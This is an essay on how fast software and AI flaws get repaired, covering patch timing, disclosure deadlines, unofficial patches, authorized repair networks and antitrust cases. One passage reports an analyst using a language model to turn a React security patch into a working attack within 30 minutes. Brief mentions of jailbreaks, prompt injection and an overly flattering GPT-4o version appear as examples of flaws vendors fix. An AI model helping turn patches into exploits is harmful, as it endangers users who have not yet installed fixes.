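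Liability is one way to raise that share. *A Comparative Analysis of Software Liability Policies* compares liability for users' losses, liability for what users spend on installing patches, and mandatory security standards. Liability for losses raises s directly. Making vendors pay for installation would have less effect on hosted AI, because its customers install nothing, though it might matter if it also covered the cost of testing an update.

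Reputation has a similar effect, but mainly for failures that people can see. OpenAI's quick correction of the overly flattering version of GPT-4o is consistent with the calculation but doesn't confirm it, because restoring an earlier version was an unusually easy fix.

The vendor and the deployer bear less of the harm when some of it falls on bystanders, such as the London patient with the false diabetes record, because bystanders have no subscription to cancel. If half of the harm the two companies had been bearing falls on bystanders instead, both take about 41% longer to make a repair. Letting the deployer make the repair doesn't solve this, because the deployer also neglects harm it doesn't bear.

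Unreported harm slows the vendor down in much the same way. A vendor that learns of and pays for only a quarter of the harm takes 100 days to fix a flaw instead of 50. Vendors without a reporting channel may therefore be slow partly because they don't know how much damage a flaw is doing.

Outside repair can be faster than the vendor's but still be the worse choice because of its cost. In the example, the deployer remains faster until its costs are nine times the vendor's, but above about 5.3 times, the extra spending outweighs the harm it prevents. The vendor may cause some of that extra cost. Swire argues in *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security* that companies with monopoly power are likely to hide more about how their systems work than is best for society. A vendor that withholds its logs and documentation makes outside diagnosis more expensive, and can then cite the expense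 as a reason to leave repairs to the vendor.

### Would the deployer make the repair?

A deployer with permission to fix a flaw may still prefer to wait for the vendor. In the original example, the harm costs the deployer $3,600 a day, so waiting 50 days for the vendor costs it $180,000. Making its own fix would cost it $240,000, half for the work and half for its share of the harm in the meantime. The deployer will therefore wait, even though making its own fix would save society $67,000.

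A right to repair would therefore change nothing in this case if the deployer trusted the vendor to deliver on day 50. The deployer would make its own fix only if it expected to wait more than about 67 days. For a single deployer with these costs, the right is most useful as protection against a vendor that is extremely slow or never fixes the flaw. If an independent repairer could do the work for less money, the right would be worth using at shorter expected waits.

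Mitigations are often a better option for deployers because they cost less than root fixes. Suppose the deployer can add a filter on the first day that cuts the harm from $10,000 to $2,000 a day. The vendor then has less reason to hurry and takes about 112 days to deliver the root fix instead of 50. The total cost still falls from $520,000 to about $233,000, plus the cost of the filter. The deployer's own share of the harm falls by almost $100,000, so the filter is worth buying for the deployer if it costs less than that. The date of the root fix alone is therefore a misleading measure of whether the filter helped.

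## Do competition and public disclosure make software vendors patch faster?

Vendors of ordinary software seem to release fixes sooner when a flaw becomes public, and usually also when other vendors' products share the flaw. Their record is the closest measured parallel to how AI vendors fix failures. Customers receive a closed program as machine code, which in practice usually only the vendor can change. An open-source program comes with the code its programmers wrote, so anyone with the skill can repair their own copy.

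### When a flaw becomes public

The main study of disclosure is *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2010). It used flaws recorded by CERT/CC and by SecurityFocus, a website that published security holes, to estimate the chance that a vendor would release a patch on a given day if it hadn't already. Disclosure made that chance nearly two and a half times as high. For example, a vendor with a steady 1% chance of patching each day would take 100 days on average, and one with a 2.5% chance would take 40. The study also found that open-source vendors patched faster than closed-source ones, and that both kinds patched severe flaws faster.

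The size of the effect is uncertain because flaws aren't randomly assigned to public or private disclosure. Shape of Code's *Does public disclosure of vulnerabilities improve vendor response?* (2016) reanalysed the researchers' data from 2001 to 2003. In the raw data, publicly disclosed flaws went unpatched for longer than privately reported ones. The blog suggests that finders tend to report the most dangerous flaws privately and that vendors fix those first. After adjusting for severity and other differences, it concludes that patches for privately reported flaws took 35% longer, or 63% in a later version.

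The statistical output on the blog doesn't support the 35%. In this type of model, a positive coefficient means an earlier patch, and the coefficient for private reporting is positive on average. The effect also changes direction between years. For a flaw of average severity, private reporting is associated with about 2.8 times the daily chance of a patch in 2001 but only 0.7 times in 2003. The blog describes the model's quality as very poor, so this rough exercise doesn't overturn the original study, but it shows how much the answer depends on the year and the adjustments. As in the study, open-source vendors patch faster in this model, with a 24% higher daily chance of releasing a patch.

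Other research found no such advantage. *Increasing software security through open source or closed source development?* compared 17 widely used packages, including browsers, databases and office programs. Its results suggest that patching behaviour depends on the type of application and the vendor's policy, and isn't determined by whether the source is open or closed.

Warning that a flaw exists puts pressure on the vendor, but publishing working attack code also helps criminals. Cyentia's *Prioritization to Prediction, Vol. 7* found that organisations took about 10 days longer on average to remedy flaws whose attack code came out first. Among flaws that attackers used, those with published code had nearly 15 times as much attack activity. Attackers may prefer the flaws that people write code for, but the figures don't support the idea that publishing code early speeds up repair.

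### When rivals share the flaw

Different companies often build the same component into their products and inherit the same flaw. Arora, Forman and colleagues (2005), in *Competitive and Strategic Effects in the Timing of Patch Release*, used these shared flaws to separate two pressures on vendors. The first is competition for customers, who can see that a competitor fixed the flaw first. The second is the threat of disclosure, since a patch from any affected vendor, even one in a different market, reveals the flaw to attackers. Competition for customers brought a patch forward by 52 days on average, and the threat of disclosure by about 24 days. A vendor with 10% higher sales of the product also patched about 2.5 days earlier, perhaps because the same work protected more customers.

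*Competition and patching of security vulnerabilities* (2010), the version published five years later, again found that both rivals and non-rivals speed up a vendor's patches. Its data cover 2000 to 2003, when vendors were less used to outside reports and patched more slowly, so competition may save fewer days now.

More competitors aren't always better, though. *The effect of competition intensity on software security* (Jo, 2017) models browser companies that give their product away and compete on security. Each company's best level of security is s = √((1 − B) · (n − 1)/n² · a/φ), where n is the number of companies, a is the revenue from each user, φ measures how expensive security is, and B is the share of users who will never switch.

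With one company, (n − 1)/n² is zero, so a monopolist in this model spends nothing on security. The value peaks at 1/4 with two companies and falls to 9/100 with ten. Each of ten companies can expect to win few extra users by improving its security, so each invests less. Loyal users also weaken the incentive. If three-quarters of users will never switch, every company provides half the security it would if all users might switch.

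Jo then examined 586 browser flaws that vendors patched between 2007 and 2016. Vendors patched faster when the market was concentrated in fewer companies, but a dominant vendor patched more slowly. This is compatible with the 2005 results, because a market with two or three strong rivals still has plenty of competition. In both the model and the data, customers are worst off when they depend on a dominant vendor.

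The general-purpose AI market, with a few strong vendors, looks favourable by this standard. But buyers of AI can't compare repair times, whereas browser users choose partly on security. The threat of disclosure is probably also weaker for hosted models, because a vendor that corrects a jailbreak on its own servers releases no patch that would show attackers how to use the same jailbreak on its competitors.

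### The 90-day deadline

Even where there is no competition, finders can pressure vendors by setting a publication date. Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in Google's and other companies' products, popularized the 90-day deadline. The team reports a flaw privately and gives the vendor 90 days to provide a fix. If the vendor does so, the team waits another 30 days before publishing the details, so that users have time to install the fix. Otherwise it publishes on day 90. It can allow 14 more days if the vendor commits to a date for the fix, but it gives the vendor only seven days if attackers are already using the flaw.

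Before Google Project Zero set a disclosure deadline, its researchers let vendors choose the disclosure date for more than a decade (Google Project Zero, 2019). Many fixes took over six months, and some never came. By July 2025, vendors had fixed 95.5% of 2,131 flaws within the deadline. One vendor responded 40% faster than before, and another released security updates twice as often.

Google is evaluating its own policy without a comparison group, and vendors improved for other reasons during those years. The team also acknowledges that some vendors prioritize its reports over others that have no deadline, so part of the gain may come from delaying fixes for other flaws. The deadline still looks effective, because far fewer reports seem to have gone unfixed for long periods once it was in place, even though vendors kept sole control over their products throughout.

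Schoen (2022) reported that vendors took an average of 67 days to fix the flaws that Google's Project Zero reported in 2019 and 52 days to fix those it reported in 2021. In Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency 2025*, which covers reports from June 2025 onward, the flaws that were fixed took 81 days on average, and three in Google's own BigWave component took about 200 days.

The average time to fix a flaw in 2026 is 48 days, based on the 57 fixed flaws that Google Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency* listed by 3 November. That average will probably rise because it doesn't yet include the slowest repairs. Another 44 reports were open but not yet due, and six were overdue. Five of the six overdue flaws were in Android and Pixel products made by Google, which employs the people who enforce the deadline. Two of those five had been waiting since 17 March and were months past the deadline.

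These figures mostly don't separate writing a fix from delivering it. Schoen could separate the two for browsers, because their code is public.

| Browser software | Average days from report to public patch | Average days from patch to release |
|---|---|---|
| Chrome (Google) | 5.3 | 24.6 |
| Firefox (Mozilla) | 16.6 | 21.1 |
| WebKit (Apple) | 11.6 | 61.1 |

About four-fifths of the total time passed after the patch was public. Some of that time presumably went to testing and some to waiting for the next scheduled release. Open code can still leave the vendor in control, as it did with WebKit, the engine of Apple's Safari browser. Anyone could read the patch and learn about the hole, but Apple allowed no other browser engine on the iPhone, so users there had to wait two months for Apple to ship the fix.

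It is still hard to tell when fixes reach users. Project Zero now tries to record the date a fix first reached a user's device, but that date is unknown for 46 of the 57 flaws fixed in 2026. Developers of FreeType, an open-source program for displaying fonts, fixed four flaws within four days of hearing about them, but the companies that build FreeType into their products then had to send out updates. Willis (2025) announced that Project Zero would start naming the affected product within about a week of each report, partly so that such companies can prepare.

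### Why AI makes waiting riskier

Keeping a flaw secret for 90 days makes sense if nobody else is likely to find it and if attackers need time to learn from the patch. The security analyst Himanshu Anand argues in The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes* that AI has weakened both assumptions. When Anand reported a flaw that let shoppers pay nothing at an online store, ten other people had already reported it within six weeks. With that many people reporting the flaw, it is quite likely that someone willing to exploit it also knew about it.

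Anand also compared the old and new code of React, a popular tool for building websites, after its developers released security patches. With a language model's help, Anand used the differences to build a working attack in 30 minutes, a job that used to take experienced people days. Arora, Nandkumar and Telang (2006), in *Does information security attack frequency increase with vulnerability disclosure?*, had already found that patching a previously unknown flaw causes a spike in attacks. AI leaves users less time to install the patch before that spike.

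Developers of Linux, the open-source operating system, lost the head start that secrecy was meant to give them. In spring 2026, Hyunwoo Kim found a serious flaw, later called Dirty Frag, and agreed with the organisations that package Linux for users to keep it secret for five days. Within hours, other people found and published the same kind of flaw. Kim had already shared a fix, but none of those organisations had an update ready, and Microsoft confirmed attacks within a day.

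The average time before attackers use a new flaw has also fallen, though less dramatically. CSO Online's *Patch windows collapse as time-to-exploit accelerates* (2026) cites the security company Rapid7, which found that the mean time from a flaw's publication to its use by attackers fell from 61 days in 2024 to 28.5 in 2025. By June 2026, some suppliers put it at hours. In Infosecurity Magazine's *Patch Responsibility Remains Up for Grabs as AI Unearths Decades of Flaws*, Kevin Jones, the security chief of the drug company Bayer, said that users had normally given themselves seven to 10 days to install a patch if no public attack existed.

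Anand wants vendors to treat critical flaws as emergencies and finders to set shorter deadlines. But a shorter deadline leaves less time for testing, and hurried patches can fail. Project Zero says that several first attempts by vendors were incomplete or introduced another vulnerability. The vendor of a hosted AI model can correct it without giving attackers a file to compare with the old version. Publishing corrected open weights alerts attackers to a fault that remains in every copy not yet replaced.

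### Patches for other people's software

Sometimes an outsider fixes a closed program without the vendor's help. In December 2005 attackers began to exploit the way Windows handled Windows Metafile images. If a user viewed a malicious image, the attackers could take over the computer. Microsoft learned of the attacks on 27 December and, according to the January 2006 blog post *WMF Patch Timing*, planned to release its patch on 10 January "once testing for quality and application compatibility is complete".

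Ilfak Guilfanov, a programmer who had created a well-known tool for analysing machine code, published an unofficial fix on 31 December. It blocked the old printing function that the malicious pictures abused. Microsoft released its own patch on 5 January, five days earlier than planned. Guilfanov's fix was therefore available five days before Microsoft's patch and ten days before the planned release, which helped the people who used it because attacks were already under way.

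Those users also took a risk by installing a change to Windows that someone had written in a few days without Microsoft's authorisation. Criminals could have circulated a fake version. Specialists at the SANS Internet Storm Center, which tracks attacks, examined the fix and recommended it, but ordinary users had no way to check it. Microsoft advised people to wait for the official patch. It had good reason to test carefully because, as the blog post points out, customers remember a patch that breaks something far longer than one that works.

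0patch, a service from the Slovenian company ACROS Security, sells such repairs. Its software runs on the customer's computer and changes a few instructions of a vulnerable program in memory. The program's file is unchanged, so the customer can switch the fix off at once if it causes trouble. But the customer has to give 0patch deep access to the computer. 0patch's programmers also work without the vendor's source code or test systems, so they could miss a related fault that the vendor would see.

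The gain can be much more than five days when the vendor doesn't think a fix is necessary. A researcher reported a flaw in a Windows diagnostic tool, later nicknamed DogWalk, to Microsoft in January 2020, and Microsoft decided it wasn't a security problem. After other researchers publicized it again, 0patch released a free fix on 7 June 2022. Microsoft changed its mind and released its own fix on 9 August, 63 days later. This is probably the more relevant precedent for AI, because AI vendors reject many reports as out of scope.

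Both cases are successes that people remember, and nobody has counted how often unofficial patches fail. Both were also small repairs to programs on the customer's own machine, whereas the nearest an outsider can come to patching a hosted model is to add a filter.

### Permission or capacity?

Anyone is allowed to fix open-source software, but reported flaws in it can still go unfixed. Anthropic has used its models to search for flaws in other people's software and keeps a public ledger of the results. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (November 2026) reported that the security firm VulnCheck had counted 217 flaws marked as fixed in the ledger and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to maintainers, the people who look after a program. About 4% of the total were therefore marked as fixed. The final share should be higher, since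 many of the reports may have been recent and the ledger may miss some repairs.

Microsoft, whose main products are closed, fixed more than 600 flaws in July 2026, a record, according to Axios' *AI is breaking cybersecurity's patch playbook* (2026). It fixed more than 1,400 in October, according to Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* (2026). This one vendor thus fixed over six times as many flaws in a month as the whole ledger lists. Microsoft has thousands of paid engineers, while many open-source maintainers are volunteers.

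Microsoft's total leaves out the flaws it didn't fix, so the two numbers can't be used to compare the share of flaws each system repairs. They do show that a vendor with exclusive control can work very fast when it has the staff and wants to, and that freedom to alter the code doesn't mean there are enough people to do it. Flaws have become easy to find, but someone still has to confirm each report, write a change that doesn't break anything else, and get it to users.

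AI can write many of the patches too, but that moves much of the work to whoever reviews them. At the review stage, open-source maintainers also have a kind of exclusive control. Anyone may change their own copy, but most users install the official version, and only its maintainers can accept changes to it. A volunteer with 50 unread reports can therefore unintentionally hold up a repair as effectively as a company that lets no one else change its product.

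When a fix is finished but users can't install it, that suggests permission is the bottleneck. WebKit patches were public for two months while iPhone users waited for Apple to release them, and more programmers outside the company could not have helped. Permission was also part of the problem with DogWalk, since Microsoft had the staff to fix the flaw but had rejected the report. 0patch could fix it without Microsoft's permission only because Windows runs on the customer's machine. Most of the flaws in Anthropic's ledger, by contrast, probably lack a tested fix or somebody with time to review it.

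A deployer that has already built a good filter for an AI failure may need only the vendor's permission to insert it, but permission would not be enough to fix prompt injection.

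## Does repair by authorized services only cause delays or better work?

When manufacturers reserve tools and software for authorized services, some repairs take longer because independent repairers have to buy access or turn customers away. There is much less evidence that authorized services do better work. The figures mostly concern cars and medical devices, and few compare the same repair done by authorized and independent repairers.

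### How a network operates

A carmaker trains its dealers' technicians and supplies them with parts and diagnostic software. A technician connects a laptop or tablet to the car to read its fault codes and send it commands, such as to release an electronic parking brake or accept a new part. Many newer cars also have a secure gateway, which blocks commands from any tool whose user hasn't proved they have permission.

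A person with the right part may therefore be unable to finish the repair. TechSpot's *Tech-packed cars are driving up repair bills and insurance costs* (2026) describes the owner of a Ford pickup who replaced a faulty brake module, then bought Ford's diagnostic software and a new adapter. The software required professional security credentials, which the owner didn't have. The owner said that with the new module installed, the truck either wouldn't start or stalled as soon as it was put into gear.

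Independent shops in the United States can still get much of what dealers have. Clean-air rules require manufacturers to give outside repairers the same service information as their own branded service centres and to offer their diagnostic tools for sale, though they needn't share software code (EPA, 2026). *Vehicle Repair*, a study by GAO, the US Congress's investigative office, reports that carmakers have promised wider access in a non-binding memorandum. NASTF, the industry task force that handles disputes under the memorandum, also vets and then monitors technicians and locksmiths who need key codes and anti-theft data, with 21 brands taking part.

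Access to manufacturers' repair software costs money, though. A Nissan dealer can spread the price of Nissan's software over every car it services, while a neighbourhood mechanic may see five makes in a morning and need software for each. Manufacturers earn money from these subscriptions and from parts, and dealers from parts and labour. *Closing Shop* (Wiens, Proctor and O'Reilly, 2026) cites a 2020 comparison in which Massachusetts dealers charged 36% more than independent shops for the same work.

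Manufacturers can also steer customers to their authorized repair networks. Most new cars send fault codes and other data to the manufacturer, and some then tell the driver to visit a dealer. If the owner agrees, GM sends maintenance alerts to a participating dealer, which can contact the owner to schedule the work. Chad Bechtel of Precision Tune Auto Care told Wiens and colleagues that his shop could order parts before customers arrived if it had the same data. A dealer may be faster partly because the manufacturer doesn't give other shops this information.

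### How much time do independent shops lose?

Mechanics surveyed for *Closing Shop* estimated that they lose 1.25 hours on each repair that needs the manufacturer's software. They spend the time buying access, downloading programs, logging in and waiting. In the same survey, 88% said they had refused work at least once in the previous year because software was missing or unaffordable.

All three organisations behind *Closing Shop* want the law to change. US PIRG Education Fund campaigns for a right to repair, iFixit sells repair tools and parts, and FULU opposes manufacturers' restrictions on what owners can do with their products. Their recommendations include making basic diagnostic software free and capping the price of other software.

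Mechanics who dislike the software may also have been more likely to answer the survey behind *Closing Shop*. In *Right to Repair Survey*, Ferraina (2026) told an online forum for technicians that a right-to-repair worker had brought a PIRG survey into the shop, and shared the survey's address so that others could respond. Ferraina reported few problems overall but had almost stopped working on German cars because reprogramming them took so long. The PIRG survey was quite possibly the same one. If so, some respondents volunteered after reading a complaint about repair software.

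The 88% figure also doesn't show how often shops turned cars away, because a shop that turned away one car all year counts the same as one that turned away a car every day.

The headline estimate, that lost time costs $12 billion a year, depends on more assumptions. Wiens and colleagues estimate that one in five repairs at independent shops requires manufacturer software, which implies about 66 million such repairs a year. At 1.25 hours each, they take 83 million hours, worth about $11.6 billion at a typical shop rate of $140 an hour, not counting the subscriptions.

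The 1.25 hours is a median, but a national total needs the mean. If mechanics lose most of a day on a few jobs, the mean is higher and the true total could exceed $12 billion. But mechanics can work on another car while a program downloads, so not all of that time is lost. Dealers' technicians presumably have to log in and wait too, so the extra time that independents lose must be less than 1.25 hours. The $140 rate is reasonable for a fully booked shop but too high for one with time to spare. The total is therefore a rough guess, and the 1.25 hours relies on the memories of mechanics, some of whom were probably annoyed.

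Other surveys support the general finding. The Auto Care Association's *84% of Independent Repair Shops View Vehicle Data Access as Top Issue* (2024) reports a survey of 407 people at independent shops, in which 51% said their shop sent up to five vehicles a month to a dealer because of problems with vehicle data. A separate survey it cites found that shops worked two to four hours on each such car before giving up. The association, which lobbies for a repair law, found in its follow-up, *Repair shop trends amidst a challenging consumer environment* (2026), that many shops were still sending cars to dealers and that luxury and electric models were the most likely to need dealer-only tools.

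GAO has less of a stake in the outcome. According to 404 Media's *The car repair apocalypse could soon be upon us*, the agency found that independent repair was still widely available, but nine of the 14 independent shops it interviewed described limits on the data they could get. Access seems to be worse for commercial vehicles. In Fleet Maintenance's *Exercising your Right to Repair*, an industry source said that non-dealer shops find it "very difficult" to get the manufacturers' diagnostic tools for these vehicles.

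Some of these shops would turn work away even if manufacturers gave them full access. Modern driver-assistance sensors need precise calibration after a bumper repair or wheel alignment. BNN Bloomberg's *Auto repair shops face big hurdles as cars get more technologically advanced* (2026) describes a study in which about a third of the independent shops interviewed either couldn't do this calibration or found it uneconomic. Free software would help a shop that has the equipment and too few customers to justify a subscription, but it wouldn't help a shop without the equipment.

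A refusal usually delays the car's owner more than a slow login does. The owner has to make another appointment, perhaps far away, since more than a million Americans live over 100 miles from the nearest Nissan dealer. The dealer may also be busy; Kia told Consumer Reports that its recent sales had outgrown some dealers' service capacity (*Car Owners Favor Independent Repair Shops*). None of these surveys measured the owner's total wait, from the first visit to an independent shop to a working car, which would best show how much delay the network causes.

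### Farms and hospitals

A short repair delay can cost a farmer a lot if the weather is about to turn. Farmers' complaints about waiting for dealers at harvest led to litigation against Deere, but they are anecdotes, and attempts to quantify them are weak. US PIRG estimated in 2023 that tractor downtime costs American farmers $3 billion a year, but it had surveyed only 53 farmers, so a few bad harvests could have changed the total considerably. A better measurement would compare the waits for two similar breakdowns, one that any mechanic could fix and one that needed the dealer's software.

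During the COVID-19 pandemic, hospital technicians complained that manufacturers withheld manuals, parts and passwords for ventilators and other equipment. In response, iFixit published a free collection of medical repair manuals in 2020. At an FDA workshop in 2016, hospital groups had already described manufacturers that refused to supply manuals or training, and urgent repairs by their own engineers that had prevented crises during patient care. A technician already in the building has an obvious advantage when a machine fails during treatment. But counting refusals doesn't measure how many hours a ventilator stood idle, or how soon the manufacturer's own engineer could have come.

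### Do independent repairers make more mistakes?

The most thorough review of this question is the FDA's *Report on the Quality, Safety, and Effectiveness of Servicing of Medical Devices* (2018), which Congress ordered. The agency searched the problem reports in its public database from March 1992 to June 2017 and found 4,301 that mentioned a repair by an independent company. These included 40 deaths, 294 serious injuries and 3,791 malfunctions.

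AdvaMed's *Third-Party Servicing of Medical Devices* (2020) cites these figures under a heading about patient harm. AdvaMed represents device manufacturers and wants independent repairers to follow the same rules as its members. Only three of the 40 death reports had enough information for the FDA to conclude that servicing had caused or contributed to the death. Two of the three people were engineers working on scanners, and the third died after someone incorrectly reinstalled a patient lift rail.

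The 4,301 reports can't show whether independent repairers do worse work than manufacturers, because the FDA's search left out repairs by manufacturers and by hospital staff. They also can't be used to calculate a failure rate, because nobody knows how many repairs independents did over those 25 years. The FDA could only estimate the number of servicing firms, at between 16,520 and 20,830. Manufacturers filed 4,240 of the reports, almost 99%, and many of them compete with the repairers they were describing. But independent repairers don't have to report problems, so some of their mistakes probably never reached the database.

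ECRI, the patient-safety organisation, searched 2.1 million FDA reports from 2006 to 2015 for problems with maintenance or repair, whether by manufacturers or others, and found 86. It concluded that neither group's servicing posed a safety problem. This is reassuring, though a hospital may not realise that an old repair caused a new failure.

The FDA also counted 40 complaints about inadequate servicing since 2009, 29 against manufacturers and 10 against independent repairers. Some of the complaints were about refusals to supply manuals or parts, so the higher count for manufacturers doesn't mean that they did worse work. The only complaint that reported injuries, to two patients, concerned an independent company that had allegedly repaired an infusion pump with defective parts.

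The FDA concluded that it didn't have enough evidence to tell whether there was a widespread problem or to justify new rules. It added that many manufacturers and independents provide safe, high-quality servicing, and that the health system needs the independents. AdvaMed (2018) objected that these conclusions seem contradictory. They aren't quite, because the FDA could know that many repairs are done well without knowing how many are done badly. But AdvaMed is right that the review doesn't show that independent repair is as safe as the manufacturers' own.

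The FDA searched the medical literature and found 502 articles published since 2008. Only one addressed the question, and it didn't record who had made the repairs.

One small comparison favours manufacturers. Surgeons use a flexible ureteroscope, a thin bendable instrument with a camera, to reach the kidney through the bladder. *A comprehensive literature-based equation to compare cost-effectiveness of a flexible ureteroscopy program* cites a study in which these instruments lasted for an average of 11.1 operations after a repair by the manufacturer and 6.9 after a repair by an outside company. New ones lasted for 44. Repair quality may not explain the whole 60% gap, since hospitals may have sent the manufacturer and the outside company instruments with different damage. The numbers are also in some doubt, because *Comparative investigation of reusable and single–use flexible endoscopes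 for urological interventions* cites what appears to be the same study and gives the 11.1 as hours of use.

### What car owners think

Car owners tend to prefer independent shops. Consumer Reports asked 10,973 of its members about 11,670 repairs in 2023, and independent shops as a group scored higher than dealers or chains on every measure, including quality of work, time taken, fixing the problem at the first attempt, price and honesty. Consumer Reports (2009) and Consumer Reports (2012) found the same preference in much larger surveys.

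Satisfaction is an imperfect measure of quality, because most drivers can't inspect a brake repair and a high bill may lower their ratings of everything else. Dealers and independents also work on different cars. About 80% of owners of 2023 models took them to a dealer for repairs, compared with 18% of owners of cars from 2000. Dealers probably get more of the difficult electronic faults, including those that independents turned away. The survey left out warranty and recall work, which dealers do for free and which might have improved their ratings.

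Even so, if authorized repair were much better, so many answers should show some sign of it. 85% of members said the shop fixed the problem the first time, and 68% said the repair took a day or less. Dealers' scores also varied a lot by brand, with Lexus and Mazda doing well and Jeep and Kia badly, so belonging to a network doesn't guarantee good service.

A before-and-after study of a repair law would avoid some of these problems, but there doesn't seem to be one that measures speed or quality. Researchers might be able to do one in Massachusetts, where voters approved a law in 2020 that requires carmakers to open their cars' wireless data to owners and independent shops. The study could compare waiting times and repeat repairs there with those in neighbouring states, before and after carmakers comply. An earlier Massachusetts law is less useful because carmakers extended its main terms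 to the whole country through their memorandum, leaving no other states for comparison.

### The case for networks

Dealers' technicians have factory training and work on similar cars every day. Consumer Reports recommends dealers for software updates, infotainment problems and safety-sensor calibration. It considers independent shops just as good for most other repairs. It says many of their mechanics used to work for dealers, so independent shops also benefit from factory training.

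Factory parts are often the best fit, but independent shops can usually buy them too. Using other parts can be dangerous. One submission to the FDA described a ventilator that malfunctioned and contributed to two deaths after a company outside the manufacturer's network had serviced it with other firms' parts, assembled it wrongly and left out a filter. Another described anaesthesia machines that grew mould after their own manufacturer maintained them poorly. The FDA hadn't confirmed either account.

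A network of authorized repairers also protects the manufacturer's reputation. If a scanner fails after a careless repair, the hospital may blame the manufacturer. At the FDA's workshop, Peter Weems, who represented makers of imaging equipment, said that bad repairs can also interfere with later servicing and upgrades and expose the manufacturer to legal claims. These risks are a reasonable argument for setting standards and recording who did each repair, but a weaker one for excluding independent repairers who meet those standards.

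The warranty is the easiest benefit to value, since the owner gets a free repair. But the repair is free because the manufacturer pays for it, and the manufacturer could pay an independent shop to do the same work. The ureteroscope study roughly measures how long a manufacturer's repairs last, but it doesn't separate the effects of training from those of parts. No one seems to have measured how much authorized repair protects the brand.

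### Partners of AI vendors

AI vendors have no dealers, but many certify integrators, companies that build a vendor's models into other organisations' systems. Some vendors also give selected partners early access to new models or direct contact with engineers. There are no good figures on whether these partners correct failures faster or better than other companies, so everything in this section is extrapolated from machine repair.

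A car dealer gets the tools to complete most repairs, but an authorized integrator usually can't change a hosted model any more than other customers can. Its main advantage is likely to be early information. If the integrator can test a new version two weeks before everyone else, its customers may get a working fix on the day of release, when other deployers are only starting their tests. Like a dealer that receives car data from the manufacturer, the integrator would look faster partly because the vendor had given it information first.

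The problem small shops face also applies to AI integrators. An integrator that specialises in one vendor's models can spread the cost of certification over many customers, but one that works with five vendors has to pay and train for five certifications. Customers who want an integrator independent enough to recommend a different model may therefore have fewer firms to choose from.

The FDA's distinction between servicing and remanufacturing would be harder to apply to language models. Servicing returns a device to its original specifications, while remanufacturing significantly changes its performance, safety or intended use and falls under the stricter rules for manufacturers. The FDA found that most complaints and reports blaming bad servicing were about remanufacturing. The line is harder to draw for a language model because no specification lists the right answer to every question someone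 might ask it, the way a pump's specifications list the correct pressure. An integrator that adds a filter to stop a chatbot from giving diet advice could call this a repair, and the vendor could call it a change to the product. Unless their contract says which changes count as repairs, they may have to settle that disagreement before anyone fixes the chatbot.

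## When do antitrust courts forbid a locked repair market?

US antitrust law usually lets a company keep repairs to itself. A court may object if the company uses its power over one product to shut competitors out of the market for another, or if customers couldn't foresee how its restrictions would affect them. The leading cases concern copiers, surgical robots and tractors.

### Tying and monopolization

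Tying means selling one product only to customers who agree to buy another. Judge Koh (2026), in *Surgical Instrument Service Company, Inc. v. Intuitive Surgical, Inc*, gives the example of IBM, which once leased its tabulating machines only to customers who used IBM's cards to record their data. IBM's only competitor in the machines was smaller, so customers had little choice. In 1936 the Supreme Court ruled the arrangement illegal because it created a monopoly in the cards.

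A company can lawfully hold a monopoly because customers prefer its product, but it commits monopolization if it gains or keeps one by excluding competitors. A manufacturer might do that by cutting off independent repairers' supply of parts or by threatening customers who hire them.

The outcome of either kind of case usually depends on how the court defines the market. The Supreme Court has observed that "market definition generally determines the result of the case". A company that sells a tenth of all copiers has little power in the copier market, but may be the only source of parts that fit its own machines. To test a proposed market, a court asks whether a single company controlling all of it could profitably raise prices above the competitive level. If customers would buy something else instead, the proposed market is too narrow.

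A plaintiff who proves that the market exists must still show that the restriction substantially harms competition there. The company can defend the restriction at that stage, for example by arguing that it protects patients.

### Why competition in copiers didn't settle the Kodak case

Independent firms that repaired Kodak's photocopiers sued the company, complaining that it had adopted policies that made it harder for them to compete. They accused Kodak of tying spare parts, which it controlled, to its own repair service.

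Kodak asked the courts to end the case without a trial. It argued that a company with competitors in the copier market could not have power over parts and repairs, because buyers would respond to expensive repairs by choosing another brand, and its copier sales would collapse. Kodak offered no evidence that it lacked this power.

In 1992 the Supreme Court refused to accept as a general rule that competition in copier sales protects customers in the repair market. Buyers might lack the information to work out what a Kodak copier would cost over its lifetime, or be unable to do the calculation. Even those who could might find it too expensive to switch once they owned the machine. The Court treated whether competition had protected Kodak's customers as a question of fact and let the repairers try to prove that it hadn't. A jury later sided with the repairers.

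Justice Antonin Scalia, in dissent, thought Kodak's lack of market power in copiers should have ended the case, and warned that the decision "threatens to release a torrent of litigation". The concern is serious because nearly every manufacturer is the main source of something for its own brand. If that alone made it a monopolist, ordinary companies could face antitrust suits over their printer ink or spare keys. But Scalia agreed that a manufacturer with a monopoly over the equipment itself breaks the law if it ties parts or supplies to that equipment.

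### The four factors from Epic v. Apple

The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, later made claims like the one against Kodak harder to win. Epic Games, a video game developer, sued Apple over the iPhone's App Store. Because Apple had only about 15% of the world smartphone market, Epic claimed that Apple had power over the distribution of iPhone apps, rather than over phones, and used that power to make developers use its payment system.

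The court started from the presumption that people who buy in a competitive market knowingly accept the restrictions that come with the product. In its 2023 decision it held that a plaintiff can overcome this presumption only by proving four things, now called the Kodak/Epic factors:

1. Customers don't generally know about the restrictions when they buy the original product.
2. Significant information costs prevent them from accurately estimating what the product will cost over its lifetime.
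3. Switching to another product would have significant costs, in money or otherwise.
4. The ordinary rules for defining a market don't undermine the claim that this one brand is a market of its own.

Epic failed this test, and six months later a group of developers who had challenged Apple's rules for apps about COVID-19 failed it too. But the same court had let a similar claim against the copier company IKON go ahead in 2008, because the plaintiff had alleged facts suggesting that customers hadn't knowingly given up their choices. A company that announces its restrictions before the sale is therefore much safer from these claims than one that reveals them afterwards.

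### The surgical instrument that stopped after ten uses

Intuitive Surgical makes the da Vinci, a robot that surgeons control from a console to operate through small incisions. More than 5,000 are installed in the United States, compared with a few dozen similar robots from all its competitors combined. The robot's arms hold small instruments called EndoWrists, such as scissors and forceps. Each instrument contains a counter, usually set at ten, that drops by one whenever a surgeon uses it, however briefly, and the instrument stops working when the counter reaches zero.

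Intuitive says it introduced the counter because of engineering limits and concern for patients. One of its founding business plans also described a model "based on recurring revenue" from instruments that hospitals could reuse only as often as Intuitive allowed. Both motives may be real. Intuitive's marketing department chose the target number of uses, and the company tested safety only up to that number, so its tests couldn't show whether an eleventh use would be dangerous.

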